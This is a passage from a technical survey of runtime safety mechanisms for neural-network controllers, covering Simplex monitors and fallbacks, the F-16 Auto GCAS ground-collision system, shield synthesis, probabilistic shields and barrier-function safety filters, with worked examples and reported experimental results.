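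In the car example, the new plan is to accelerate for a tenth of a second and then brake to a stop. In simulation, the car hits the wall under this plan, so the monitor rejects it. The car instead carries out the next command in the plan it stored a moment earlier, which is to brake.

The proof is again an induction, this time over plans. The system starts with a plan that is safe indefinitely. The monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first command is carried out. The system therefore stays safe whatever the network and the fallback produce. If the fallback crashes or the simulation takes too long, the machine can follow the stored plan in the meantime. The proof assumes that the monitor is correct, the model is accurate, and someone supplies the first safe plan.

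A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, but a parked car would never move. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, called transparency, that the network is in control at every step if all its actions are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. These conditions are demanding, and a fallback that often fails to find a plan will cause needless interventions. A bad fallback reduces performance in this design, whereas it could make the original Simplex architecture unsafe.

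Mehmood and colleagues first tested the design on simulated robots that start in a circle and have to swap sides. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

The second test used simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback was a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with its original lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes compressed into a set of small neural networks. The system was designed mainly for two aircraft, but Mehmood and colleagues applied it to more. They required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart and compared the results with and without the monitor's checks.

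| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, collision-avoidance networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone violated even the 500-foot limit that defines a near mid-air collision. With four, they kept the aircraft safe by sending them on wide detours, while Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly much closer to their intended straight lines. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

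The check has to finish before the next command is due. The aircraft chose new commands every two seconds, and simulating one aircraft on a laptop ran about 55 times faster than real time. If one processor had to simulate all fifteen in turn, it could simulate only the next seven seconds or so of flight between commands, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Faster code or more processors would solve this. The aircraft simulations also assumed that the model was exact. For seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues instead calculated every position that sensor errors or small disturbances could produce, which took around two milliseconds.

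### Several fallbacks

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) argues against doing the whole check at run time, because this risks missed deadlines on the small computers that robots carry. A safe region fixed in advance avoids this problem, but it must hold in the worst conditions the robot might meet, so it is smaller than necessary in other conditions.

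This design uses more than one fallback controller. Before deployment, engineers work out where each fallback can recover the robot under different ranges of conditions. While the robot drives, the monitor combines these results into the region that applies at that moment. The network can operate in a larger area because another fallback may succeed where one would fail. The monitor can also choose the fallback that recovers fastest. However, having several fallbacks complicates the proof. Switching between controllers that are each stable can make the system unstable, so engineers have to restrict the switching, for instance by setting a minimum time between changes.

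Jäger and colleagues tested the design in simulation and on a real wheeled robot that follows a path. The design kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when the main controller had learned by imitating demonstrations. The monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

Aircraft designers have long used several fallbacks. Hobbs and colleagues describe a mid-air collision avoidance system with nine escape manoeuvres. Such systems commonly wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and then fly it, which leaves the pilot in control for as long as possible. How best to combine fallbacks for different dangers is still an open question, since a climb that avoids a hill might lead into another aircraft.

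A fallback is also useless if the network's software can stop it from running. Neural networks usually run on general-purpose operating systems such as Linux, which are large, vulnerable to attack and unpredictable in their timing. Nesti and colleagues divide a single chip into two partitions, with the network on one side and the sensors, motors, monitor and fallback on the other. Each side has its own operating system, and a hypervisor, a small program running beneath both, keeps them apart. If the network's output arrives late, the monitor can treat the delay as a fault and switch to the fallback.

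Nesti and colleagues tried the design on a pendulum and a rover, and in both cases the fallback prevented failures that the network would have caused. The guarantee is stronger for the pendulum because they calculated a region from which the fallback provably recovers. The rover's surroundings were too complicated to describe in equations, so its monitor enforces limits that the designers chose for speed and distance to obstacles. These limits are a reasonable precaution, but the induction proof doesn't cover them.

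### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The best field evidence comes from a system in which the unverified controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious F-16 student pilot in May 2016, is a Simplex design. Its fallback is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The monitor constantly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began immediately, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system takes over, and it returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

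*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the US Air Force, reports that the student in the 2016 case was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft rolled upright. His instructor had been shouting at him over the radio to recover, and learned only from the recording that the software had righted the aircraft.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out how late the system could act, the researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded from these flights that an intervention less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment would not feel like a nuisance.

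Because of the same ranking, the system is designed not to act in some situations. Hobbs and colleagues list landing, aerial refuelling, flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, and any fault in the equipment that the system relies on. The pilot can also override it. Each exception is sensible, but in each case the aircraft can leave the recoverable region without a response, so the induction proof doesn't apply to the aircraft as pilots actually fly it. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98 per cent of the fatal F-16 crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground.

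Shapiro reports 103 test flights before deployment, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If the tests were typical of real use, a failure rate above roughly 1 in 550 recoveries is unlikely. That is a strong result for a rescue system, but tests alone could never establish the one-in-a-billion rates that regulators require for catastrophic failures in airliners.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) cites a 2022 Air Force figure of 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

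Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a rescue. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted all three F-22 incidents, while Lockheed Martin accepted only one. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot heard the warning and pulled up without the automatic manoeuvre. The F-22 also has a cruder version of the system, which uses a fixed minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a limit that follows the terrain. This makes it harder to tell whether the aircraft would have crashed. By any of these counts, a checked core has saved about a dozen people when the controller, in this case the pilot, was incapacitated or confused.

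A pilot is easier to protect than many networks would be, because trained pilots rarely fly towards the ground by mistake. The rescues show that the switch works when needed, but they are weaker evidence of how a machine would perform if its main controller needed rescuing every few minutes.

The US Navy's F/A-18 Super Hornets show the limits of a monitor without a fallback. They have long had a system that detects an approaching collision with the ground, but it only warns the crew and suggests how to avoid it, so it can't help a pilot who has lost consciousness. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) quotes budget documents in which the Navy accepts that automatic recovery might have averted several deadly F/A-18 crashes in the last twenty years. The Navy is now set to install automatic recovery.

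## How does a shield block or correct single actions?

Like the monitor in a Simplex design, a shield keeps the system in the safe set, but it blocks or replaces individual unsafe actions instead of handing control to a fallback controller. The network can still choose any safe action. A program computes the shield, so engineers don't have to design it by hand.

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Shield Synthesis* for hardware designs that are too complex to verify. Their example is a set of traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The lights' controller may use car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather to keep traffic moving, but the shield enforces only three rules. The two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other.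 A program produced the shield in a fraction of a second, and it needs only five memory bits and 41 logic gates.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to reinforcement learning, which trains controllers by trial and reward. Because a learner has to try actions to find out what they do, a shield can be useful during training as well as afterwards.

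### A game against the environment

Shield synthesis treats control as a game between a controller and its environment, such as wind or traffic. In each round, the controller picks an action, and the environment picks one of the outcomes that the model allows. The environment wins if the system ever violates the specification. A controller that can win whatever the environment picks is therefore safe in the real world, as long as the model includes everything the real environment can do.

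The computation has four steps:

1. Write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The operator G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step".
2. Combine the specification with the environment model into a graph of game states. Each state describes the physical situation and any history that the specification refers to, such as how long a valve has been open.
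3. Remove every state that violates the specification. Then remove every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome among the removed states. Repeat until nothing changes.
4. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all remain.

If W is the set of states left so far, each pass in step 3 keeps only

{s in W : some action a has all its possible outcomes in W}.

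The safety proof is the same induction as for the Simplex architecture, except that the final W replaces the recoverable region and any allowed action replaces the fallback's command.

### A small tank

Suppose that the water in a tank must stay between levels 1 and 6. While the inlet valve is open, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 per step. While it is closed, the level stays the same or falls by 1. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least two steps once it opens. The specification is

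G(1 ≤ level ≤ 6) and G((closed and X open) → X X open).

The second part means that if the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it is also open at the step after that.

The removal starts with all levels below 1 and above 6. The next pass looks at what the controller can do in each remaining state. If the valve has been open for only one step, it has to stay open, so at level 5 or 6 the tank could overflow and the controller could do nothing about it. The pass removes these two states. Another pass finds nothing more to remove, and the allowed actions are:

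| Level | If the valve is closed | If the valve has been open for two steps or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | open |
| 2 | either | either |
| 3 or 4 | closed | either |
| 5 or 6 | closed | closed |

If the valve is closed at level 4 and the network outputs "open", the shield keeps it closed. Opening it could raise the level to 6 after one step and 8 after two.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a larger version of this example, with a 100-litre tank and a valve that must keep each setting for three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

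A shield should also have minimal interference, which Bloem and colleagues define as changing the output only when necessary, and then as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues prove a version of this property for their shields. A shield blocks an action only if, under the model, some course of events would then lead to a violation whatever the controller does next. No shield that rules out violations completely could block less with the same model. Such a shield can still block a lot because it doesn't account for how likely each outcome is. If inflows of 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, opening the closed valve at level 3 makes the tank overflow only one time in nine, but the shield always blocks that action.

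### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can act before or after the network chooses an action. In Alshiekh and colleagues' terms, a preemptive shield gives the network a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield lets the network choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

Giving the network a list of safe actions leaves the final decision to the network, but the network must be able to accept such a list. Some common learning algorithms have versions that can. Correction works with any network, including one that somebody else trained and can't be changed, but the shield has to pick the replacement action without any information about the task. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this problem by having the network rank several actions, so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one.

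Bloem and colleagues faced a related difficulty with hardware, where an error can have more than one valid correction. If the farm road has green and the controller outputs green for both roads, the shield could change this to red for the highway or red for both. It can't determine which of these the controller should have output, and this affects which later outputs count as errors. The shield therefore tracks both possibilities until later outputs resolve the ambiguity. After an error, it may depart from the controller's output for at most a fixed number of steps. If a second error occurs in that time, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes its changes.

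During training, the designers also have to choose what reward the learner receives when the shield replaces its action. They can penalize the action it proposed or give it the reward that the replacement earned. If it receives the replacement's reward, the learner may never stop proposing unsafe actions, since the shield always turns them into safe ones.

### What shields did to learning

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of simulated task:

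- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting walls or, in one of them, a moving opponent.
- A car had to drive clockwise around a block without hitting the walls.
- In the submarine game Seaquest, the submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and was not allowed to surface without divers while it still had enough oxygen.
- A controller had to keep the 100-litre tank within its limits while using little energy.

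The shielded learners never broke these rules, did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in most cases learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. On Seaquest, the shield did not change the network's performance. This is encouraging because none of the simpler policies that Kohler and colleagues distilled could solve that game.

These were easy conditions for a shield. The grid-world shields had an exact model of the environment and took two seconds or less to compute. In Seaquest, the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator, while the network's only input was the screen. The set-up also mattered. In the larger grid world, the only shielded learner that found the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones.

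A network trained behind a shield may depend on it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on a two-player version of the game Snake. In most of their experiments, networks trained with a shield learned less safe policies than those trained without one, even when they received penalties for blocked actions. Because the shield prevents crashes, the network gets little practice in avoiding them. Penalties had worked much better in Phan and colleagues' pendulum test, so the result may not hold for every task, but it is a good reason to keep the shield on after training.

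### Allowing a small risk

Sometimes no action is completely safe. A delivery drone can't rule out that another aircraft will swerve into it, and any sensor can fail. If the model includes every such event, the backward removal may delete all the states and leave no shield. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) recommend probabilistic shields for these cases. The model gives each outcome a probability, and the shield blocks an action only if its risk is above a chosen limit ε.

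Let r(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within h steps from state s. It is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 in any other state when h = 0. Otherwise,

r(s, h) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′, h − 1),

where the sum is over the possible next states s′. The risk of a particular action is the same sum without the minimum. The number of steps has to be limited because over unlimited time even a tiny risk per step makes a violation almost certain.

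In the tank, with equally likely inflows, opening the closed valve has a risk of 11 per cent at level 3 and 33 per cent at level 4. A shield with a limit of 15 per cent would allow this action at level 3 and block it at level 4.

Allowing some risk can improve performance. Könighofer and colleagues simulated a drone delivering a package between buildings in gusty wind. With a risk limit of zero, the drone learned to fly the long way round a building. With limits of 3 and 5 per cent, it learned to fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with a zero limit or no shield. Higher limits also led to more collisions.

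The shield's 15 per cent limit applies to each decision, not to the whole run. The risk calculation assumes that the controller will act as safely as possible after the current action, but the shield doesn't enforce this. It would let the network open the valve at level 3 at every opportunity, and after ten such openings the probability that the tank had overflowed would be 69 per cent. Könighofer and colleagues accept this limitation because a shield that took past risks into account would be harder to compute and would block actions because of earlier risks that turned out well.

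*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the idea, uses a relative limit instead. Its shield allows an action if δ times the action's risk is no more than the risk of the safest action available. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. This rule always allows at least one action, but in a bad situation even the safest action may be very dangerous.

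They tested the shield on the game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots while ghosts give chase. The shield looked ten steps ahead. The results are averages over 300 training games:

| Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 2 | 18 minutes | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
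| 3 | 61 minutes | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield improved every score, but the player was still often captured. With three or four ghosts, the player could already be surrounded when danger came within ten steps. The mazes also differed in size, so the rows show the effect of the shield more clearly than the effect of adding ghosts.

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) bound the risk of the whole run. They point out that the method of Jansen and colleagues has no formal guarantee for the resulting policy and can violate the safety requirement in practice. Their shield gives the learner a risk budget, which starts at p, the total risk permitted. Whenever the learner acts, it assigns a budget to each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these budgets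 can't exceed the current budget, and no state can receive less than its lowest achievable risk. A forbidden state has a risk of 1, so it needs a budget of 1. The probability of ever reaching a forbidden state is therefore at most p, however long the run lasts.

Suppose that the tank's controller starts with a budget of 20 per cent and opens the valve at level 3. One time in nine the tank overflows, which uses a budget of 100 per cent. If the controller divides the rest evenly, each of the other outcomes gets 10 per cent, because 1/9 × 1 + 8/9 × 0.1 = 0.2. Opening the valve at level 3 again would use 11 per cent, which is more than the controller has left. The bound's accuracy depends on the probabilities in the model, which the method assumes are known.

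### Safety filters for continuous commands

A shield can list every safe command for a valve with two settings, but not for a car's accelerator, which has a continuous range. For the accelerator, a safety filter instead calculates the safe command closest to the network's output.

Most filters rely on a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) of the state that is zero or positive in the region the filter protects and negative outside it. Let ḣ(x, u) be the rate at which h changes when the machine carries out command u. The filter requires

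ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x),

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it can't fall at all. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−γt), which never becomes negative, so the system stays in the region.

At each moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_network‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x) and u within the machine's limits.

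For many machines, ḣ depends linearly on u, and a standard solver can find the answer fast enough to run at every control step. Hobbs and colleagues describe such filters alongside the Simplex architecture.

The car from the Simplex example shows the difference between the two. Its distance to the wall is d, its speed is v, and it needs v²/16 metres to stop, so a natural choice is h = d − v²/16. If the car accelerates at u, then ḣ = −v(1 + u/8), and the condition becomes

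u ≤ 8(γh/v − 1).

At 30 metres and 21 m/s, h is 2.44 metres. The network again outputs an acceleration of 3 m/s². With γ = 10 per second, the filter reduces it to 1.3 m/s², whereas the Simplex monitor would have braked fully. With γ = 2 per second, the filter brakes at 6.1 m/s². A smaller γ makes the car slow down earlier and more smoothly, but the filter interferes more with the network.

The condition has to hold continuously, but a computer updates its commands at intervals. If the car accelerated at 1.3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, it would be 7 millimetres outside the safe set. Engineers can prevent this with a smaller γ, faster updates or a safety margin.

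Full braking always satisfies the car's condition, so the filter can always find a command. With other barrier functions, the optimisation problem may have no solution because two requirements conflict or the motors are too weak. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to prove in advance that a shield for continuous commands will have a safe action in every state. It also covers rules that depend on history, such as a ban on going round in circles.

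The closest safe command isn't necessarily the best for the task. A robot that needs to go round an obstacle might do better with a sharp turn than with a slightly slower approach. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) also pick the nearest safe command in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, and note that choosing the best correction is still an open problem.

### The cost of computing a shield

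The backward removal takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, which is about as fast as possible, but the graph grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ states. According to the 2025 article by Könighofer and colleagues, the best current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

Leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety makes the shield's model much smaller. In one Pac-Man maze, a full model has about 10⁵⁰ states, mostly because it records which dots the player has eaten. Eating dots doesn't change how dangerous the ghosts are, so the shield can ignore the dots, which leaves about 10¹² states. Jansen and colleagues then examined only the states within ten steps of each position and dealt with each ghost separately.

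Online shields analyse only the states that the machine may soon reach. In the 2022 design by Könighofer and colleagues, the shield does this while the machine carries out its previous decision. As a robot drives along a corridor, for example, the shield calculates the risk of each turning at the next junction, allowing for everything that other robots might do in the meantime. This suits large or changing environments, but the calculation isn't guaranteed to finish in time, so the robot must be able to wait safely. The shield also calculates risk only a limited number of steps ahead, so it could let the robot enter a situation from which every way out is dangerous.

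Corsi and colleagues deal with a different problem, a specification that changes as a robot discovers new obstacles. They divide the area that the robot can see into a grid, with 400 squares in the coarsest version. An obstacle could be in any combination of squares, so preparing a shield for every case would mean computing 2⁴⁰⁰ of them. Their dynamic shield needs only one per square, computed in advance. When the robot sees obstacles, it combines the shields for the occupied squares in two steps:

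1. Allow only the actions that all of these shields allow.
2. Run the backward removal again on what is left.

The second step is necessary because two shields that are safe separately can leave no allowed action when combined. For example, one might allow only a left turn in some position, and the other only a right turn. The removal is faster than starting from scratch because the first step has already ruled out many actions.

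The robot also has to allow for obstacles it can't see yet. The shield treats everything beyond the visible area as an obstacle, and the robot keeps using its old shield until a new one covers its current position. Corsi and colleagues prove that this keeps the robot safe if the obstacles don't move.

The design was tested in simulation on 70 random navigation problems. Preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Updating them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step on average, and was up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time. But the simulated robot chose a new command every 0.1 seconds, so a real robot with similar hardware would often have to stop and wait for its shield. In some runs the robot stopped making progress.

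## How much of the network's performance does the hybrid keep?

On small control tasks, a network with a checked core usually performs better than the verified program that could replace it, and sometimes exactly as well as the network alone. The most direct evidence comes from *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019), which compares both options on the same 15 tasks. For each task, the researchers distilled the network into a short program, proved the program safe, and used it first in place of the network and then as a shield around it.

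### From network to shield

One of the tasks is to keep a pendulum upright. The state consists of the pendulum's angle η and its angular velocity ω. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a form for the program. Here it is a linear formula, action = θ₁η + θ₂ω, with two unknown numbers.
2. Search for numbers that imitate the network. The search changes them slightly at random, simulates the pendulum under the new formula, and compares the formula's actions with the network's in the same states. It then moves the numbers in the direction that improves the match. Reaching an unsafe state carries a large penalty.
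3. Look for an invariant, a region that the pendulum can never leave while the program controls it.
4. If the solver finds no invariant, try again with a smaller set of starting states. Then find further formulas for the starting states that the first one doesn't cover.

The invariant is a polynomial E(s) that is zero or negative inside the region and positive outside it. A solver looks for coefficients that meet three conditions:

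- E(s) > 0 in every unsafe state s;
- E(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state s;
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′.

The system starts with E at or below zero, and E never rises under the program, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

One search produced the formula −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes the pendulum back harder the further it leans and the faster it falls. Under a stricter lean limit of 23 degrees, the method needed three formulas, and the program chooses between them according to the state.

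At run time, the program and its invariant work like the fallback controller and recoverable region of the Simplex architecture. The machine carries out the network's action if doing so would keep E at or below zero. Otherwise, it carries out the program's action.

Zhu and colleagues assumed that a formula too simple to do a task well could still be good enough to keep the system safe. They mention earlier experiments in which a robot with a linear controller could stand up but never learned to walk efficiently. The network also helped them find the formula. When they tried to train a linear controller directly on a pendulum with a weak motor, every attempt failed, but training one to imitate a network soon succeeded.

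### Results on 15 tasks

Each controller ran 1,000 times in simulation, for 5,000 steps per run. Performance is the average number of steps the system took to settle into a steady state, so lower is better.

| Task | State variables | Failures of the bare network | Interventions by the shield | Added running time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
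| Satellite | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.4% | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| DC motor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Tape | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.6% | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Magnetic pointer | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.9% | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Suspension | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8.7% | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Blood sugar control | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 2,464 | 2,599 |
| Data centre cooling | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.7% | 14.6 | 40.1 |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
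| CartPole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| Line of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Line of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

Eight of the 15 unshielded networks violated the safety requirement, and none of the shielded ones did. This is expected from the proof, because the simulations used the same equations. The shield added a median of about 5 per cent to the running time.

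The program alone was slower than the shielded network on every task. It took a median of about 1.4 times as many steps to settle, ranging from 1.03 times for the DC motor to 3.5 times for the self-driving car.

The comparison is clearest in the first seven rows, where the shield never intervened and the shielded network therefore behaved exactly as the bare network would have. The hybrid's only drawback on these tasks was extra computing time, whereas replacing the network with the program increased the settling time by up to 175 per cent. However, these were also the tasks on which the network did not need a shield, at least in testing.

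For the other eight tasks, Zhu and colleagues did not report how quickly the bare network settled, so we can't tell from the table how much performance was lost to the interventions. The loss was probably tiny for the pendulum, where the shield changed 65 of five million decisions, or about one for each run in which the bare network failed. For the oscillator, the shield changed nearly 2 per cent of decisions, and they acknowledge that it reduced performance somewhat.

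### How far the comparison can be trusted

The comparison favours the hybrid because Zhu and colleagues designed the programs to be provably safe rather than to perform well. None contains more than four linear formulas, and less restricted programs can do much better. The CartPole program took 2.8 times as long to settle as the shielded network, but on another version of that task, Ringer and Tokic's decision tree scored nearly as much as its network. If the hybrid were compared with the best program that a solver could still verify, the gap would probably be smaller.

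The tasks are also small, and the researchers had equations for all of them. The largest has 18 variables, most of which belong to a filter that smooths a signal. Each network trained for less than 20 minutes on a desktop computer. Some performed poorly, so better training might have made many of the interventions unnecessary.

Xiong and Jagannathan, who both worked on the 2019 study, report in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that distillation often fails to produce a usable program when the network pursues complex goals besides safety. Their new shield consists of several linear controllers and a schedule for switching between them. A standard method designs the controllers only to keep the system stable, not to imitate the network. Their approach handled systems with over 800 variables, but only linear ones, and its guarantee holds with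 high probability rather than with certainty.

A program that replaces the network has to do the whole task, but a shield only has to keep the system safe, so engineers can design the shield separately when distillation fails.

### Why a checked core costs performance

In principle, a checked core need not cost anything. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove this for a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the safe set. The core of the argument is short:

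1. Consider the best policy among those that never leave the safe set. All its actions are safe, so the filter leaves them alone, and the policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it.
2. The best policy for the filtered system therefore earns at least as much.
3. It can't earn more, because every action that the machine carries out after filtering is also safe.

The baseline for the hybrid's performance is the best safe policy. A network that ignores the rules may score higher, for instance by driving through a forbidden area, but no safe controller could match that score. If the hybrid scores below the best safe policy, the filter must be blocking safe actions or the network must not have learned to work well with the filter.

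Perfect filters are rarely available. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method doesn't work beyond about six continuous variables. For larger systems, engineers have to use a smaller region than the exact method would give, which makes the filter somewhat conservative.

Zhu and colleagues' method requires a region in which a particular simple program keeps the system, and a polynomial must describe the region's edge. A polynomial of higher degree can follow the true boundary more closely, which the researchers tested by changing the highest degree allowed. The table also shows how many terms such a polynomial can have, which is (n + d)! / (n! d!) for n variables and degree d.

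| Task | Degree | Possible terms | Time to verify | Interventions | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 6 | none found in 2 hours | – | – |
| Pendulum | 4 | 15 | 23 s | 40,542 | 7.8% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 45 | 24 s | 30,787 | 8.8% |
| Self-driving | 2 | 15 | none found in 2 hours | – | – |
| Self-driving | 4 | 70 | 24 s | 128,851 | 7.0% |
| Self-driving | 8 | 495 | 25 s | 123,671 | 26.9% |
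| Line of 8 cars | 2 | 153 | 173 s | 43,952 | 8.4% |
| Line of 8 cars | 4 | 4,845 | 540 s | 37,990 | 9.2% |
| Line of 8 cars | 8 | 735,471 | none found in 2 hours | – | – |

The intervention counts are far higher than in the main results, so the set-ups presumably differed, and only comparisons within this table mean much. Going from degree 4 to degree 8 cut interventions on the pendulum by 24 per cent with almost no increase in running time. On the self-driving task, the same change cut them by only 4 per cent and almost quadrupled the added running time. For the line of eight cars, the search at degree 8 didn't finish. A more precise boundary is therefore worthwhile when there are few variables, but it soon takes too much computing time as their number grows.

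The number of interventions also depends on how often the network approaches the boundary, which seems to matter more than the boundary's precision. The shield for the oscillator intervened about 250 times for every run in which the bare network failed, because the network kept steering the system back and forth across the safety limit. Of these interventions, 74 per cent prevented an unsafe decision. The rest occurred because the heavy penalty for unsafe states had made the program more cautious than necessary. In the line of eight cars, every intervention was justified. After each correction, the network immediately output another unsafe action, so the shield had to keep intervening until the cars reached a position that the network could handle.

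A network can also come close to the boundary because its surroundings have changed. Zhu and colleagues trained larger networks until they were nearly optimal, then altered the tasks and computed new shields. Lengthening the pole in CartPole by 15 centimetres led to only 8 interventions in 1,000 runs. Adding an obstacle to the self-driving course led to 108,320, because the network had never learned to avoid it. The shield prevented the collisions but couldn't retrain the network to take a better route. Still, computing each new shield took 4 to 10 minutes, whereas training each network had taken at least 25.

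### Running the shield only where it is needed

Some shields add far more computation than the 5 per cent typical of Zhu and colleagues' shield, which only has to predict one step and evaluate a polynomial. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a shield that checks each action against 1,000 logical formulas. On Particle World, a simple navigation task, runs took 31 to 40 times as long to compute with the shield as without it. The shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, so most of the checks had no effect on the action taken.

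Leaving out the shield would have been risky. The researchers trained more than 250 networks on the task and selected the five best. None of the five collided with anything in 100 random trials, but for each one a verifier found inputs that would cause a collision.

They therefore used verification to find out where each network can do without a shield:

1. Divide the possible inputs into regions, and use random sampling to estimate which regions are safe.
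2. Run a verifier on the regions that look safe. If it finds an unsafe action in one of them, reclassify that region as unsafe.
3. Merge the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones. Some safe inputs end up inside them, which leads to unnecessary checks but doesn't weaken the guarantee.
4. At run time, activate the shield only when the current input lies in an unsafe region.

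In Particle World, this shield was active for 29 to 45 per cent of the steps, and runs took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. On a second task, in which a robot crosses an unknown area using only its own sensors, the figure fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. But Corsi and colleagues skipped step 2 for that task to save time, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

Such ratios can be misleading. A small network produces an action almost instantly, so even a modest check takes long by comparison. With a network that needs a thousand times as much computing, the same shield would hardly be noticeable.

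The method also gives up an advantage of an ordinary shield, which doesn't depend on the network. The map of safe regions applies to only one set of network parameters, so engineers must redo the verification after any retraining. In Particle World, verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per network on a cluster with 160 processors. Like direct verification, the method is limited by network size, though it can still be useful when the verifier succeeds on only part of the input space.

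*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports no violations and few overrides with the same approach. The override rate depends on how often the robot leaves the verified region and how often the network then outputs something unsafe, so the indoor navigation task could have a smaller verified region than the outdoor one and still need fewer overrides.

### Training with the filter on

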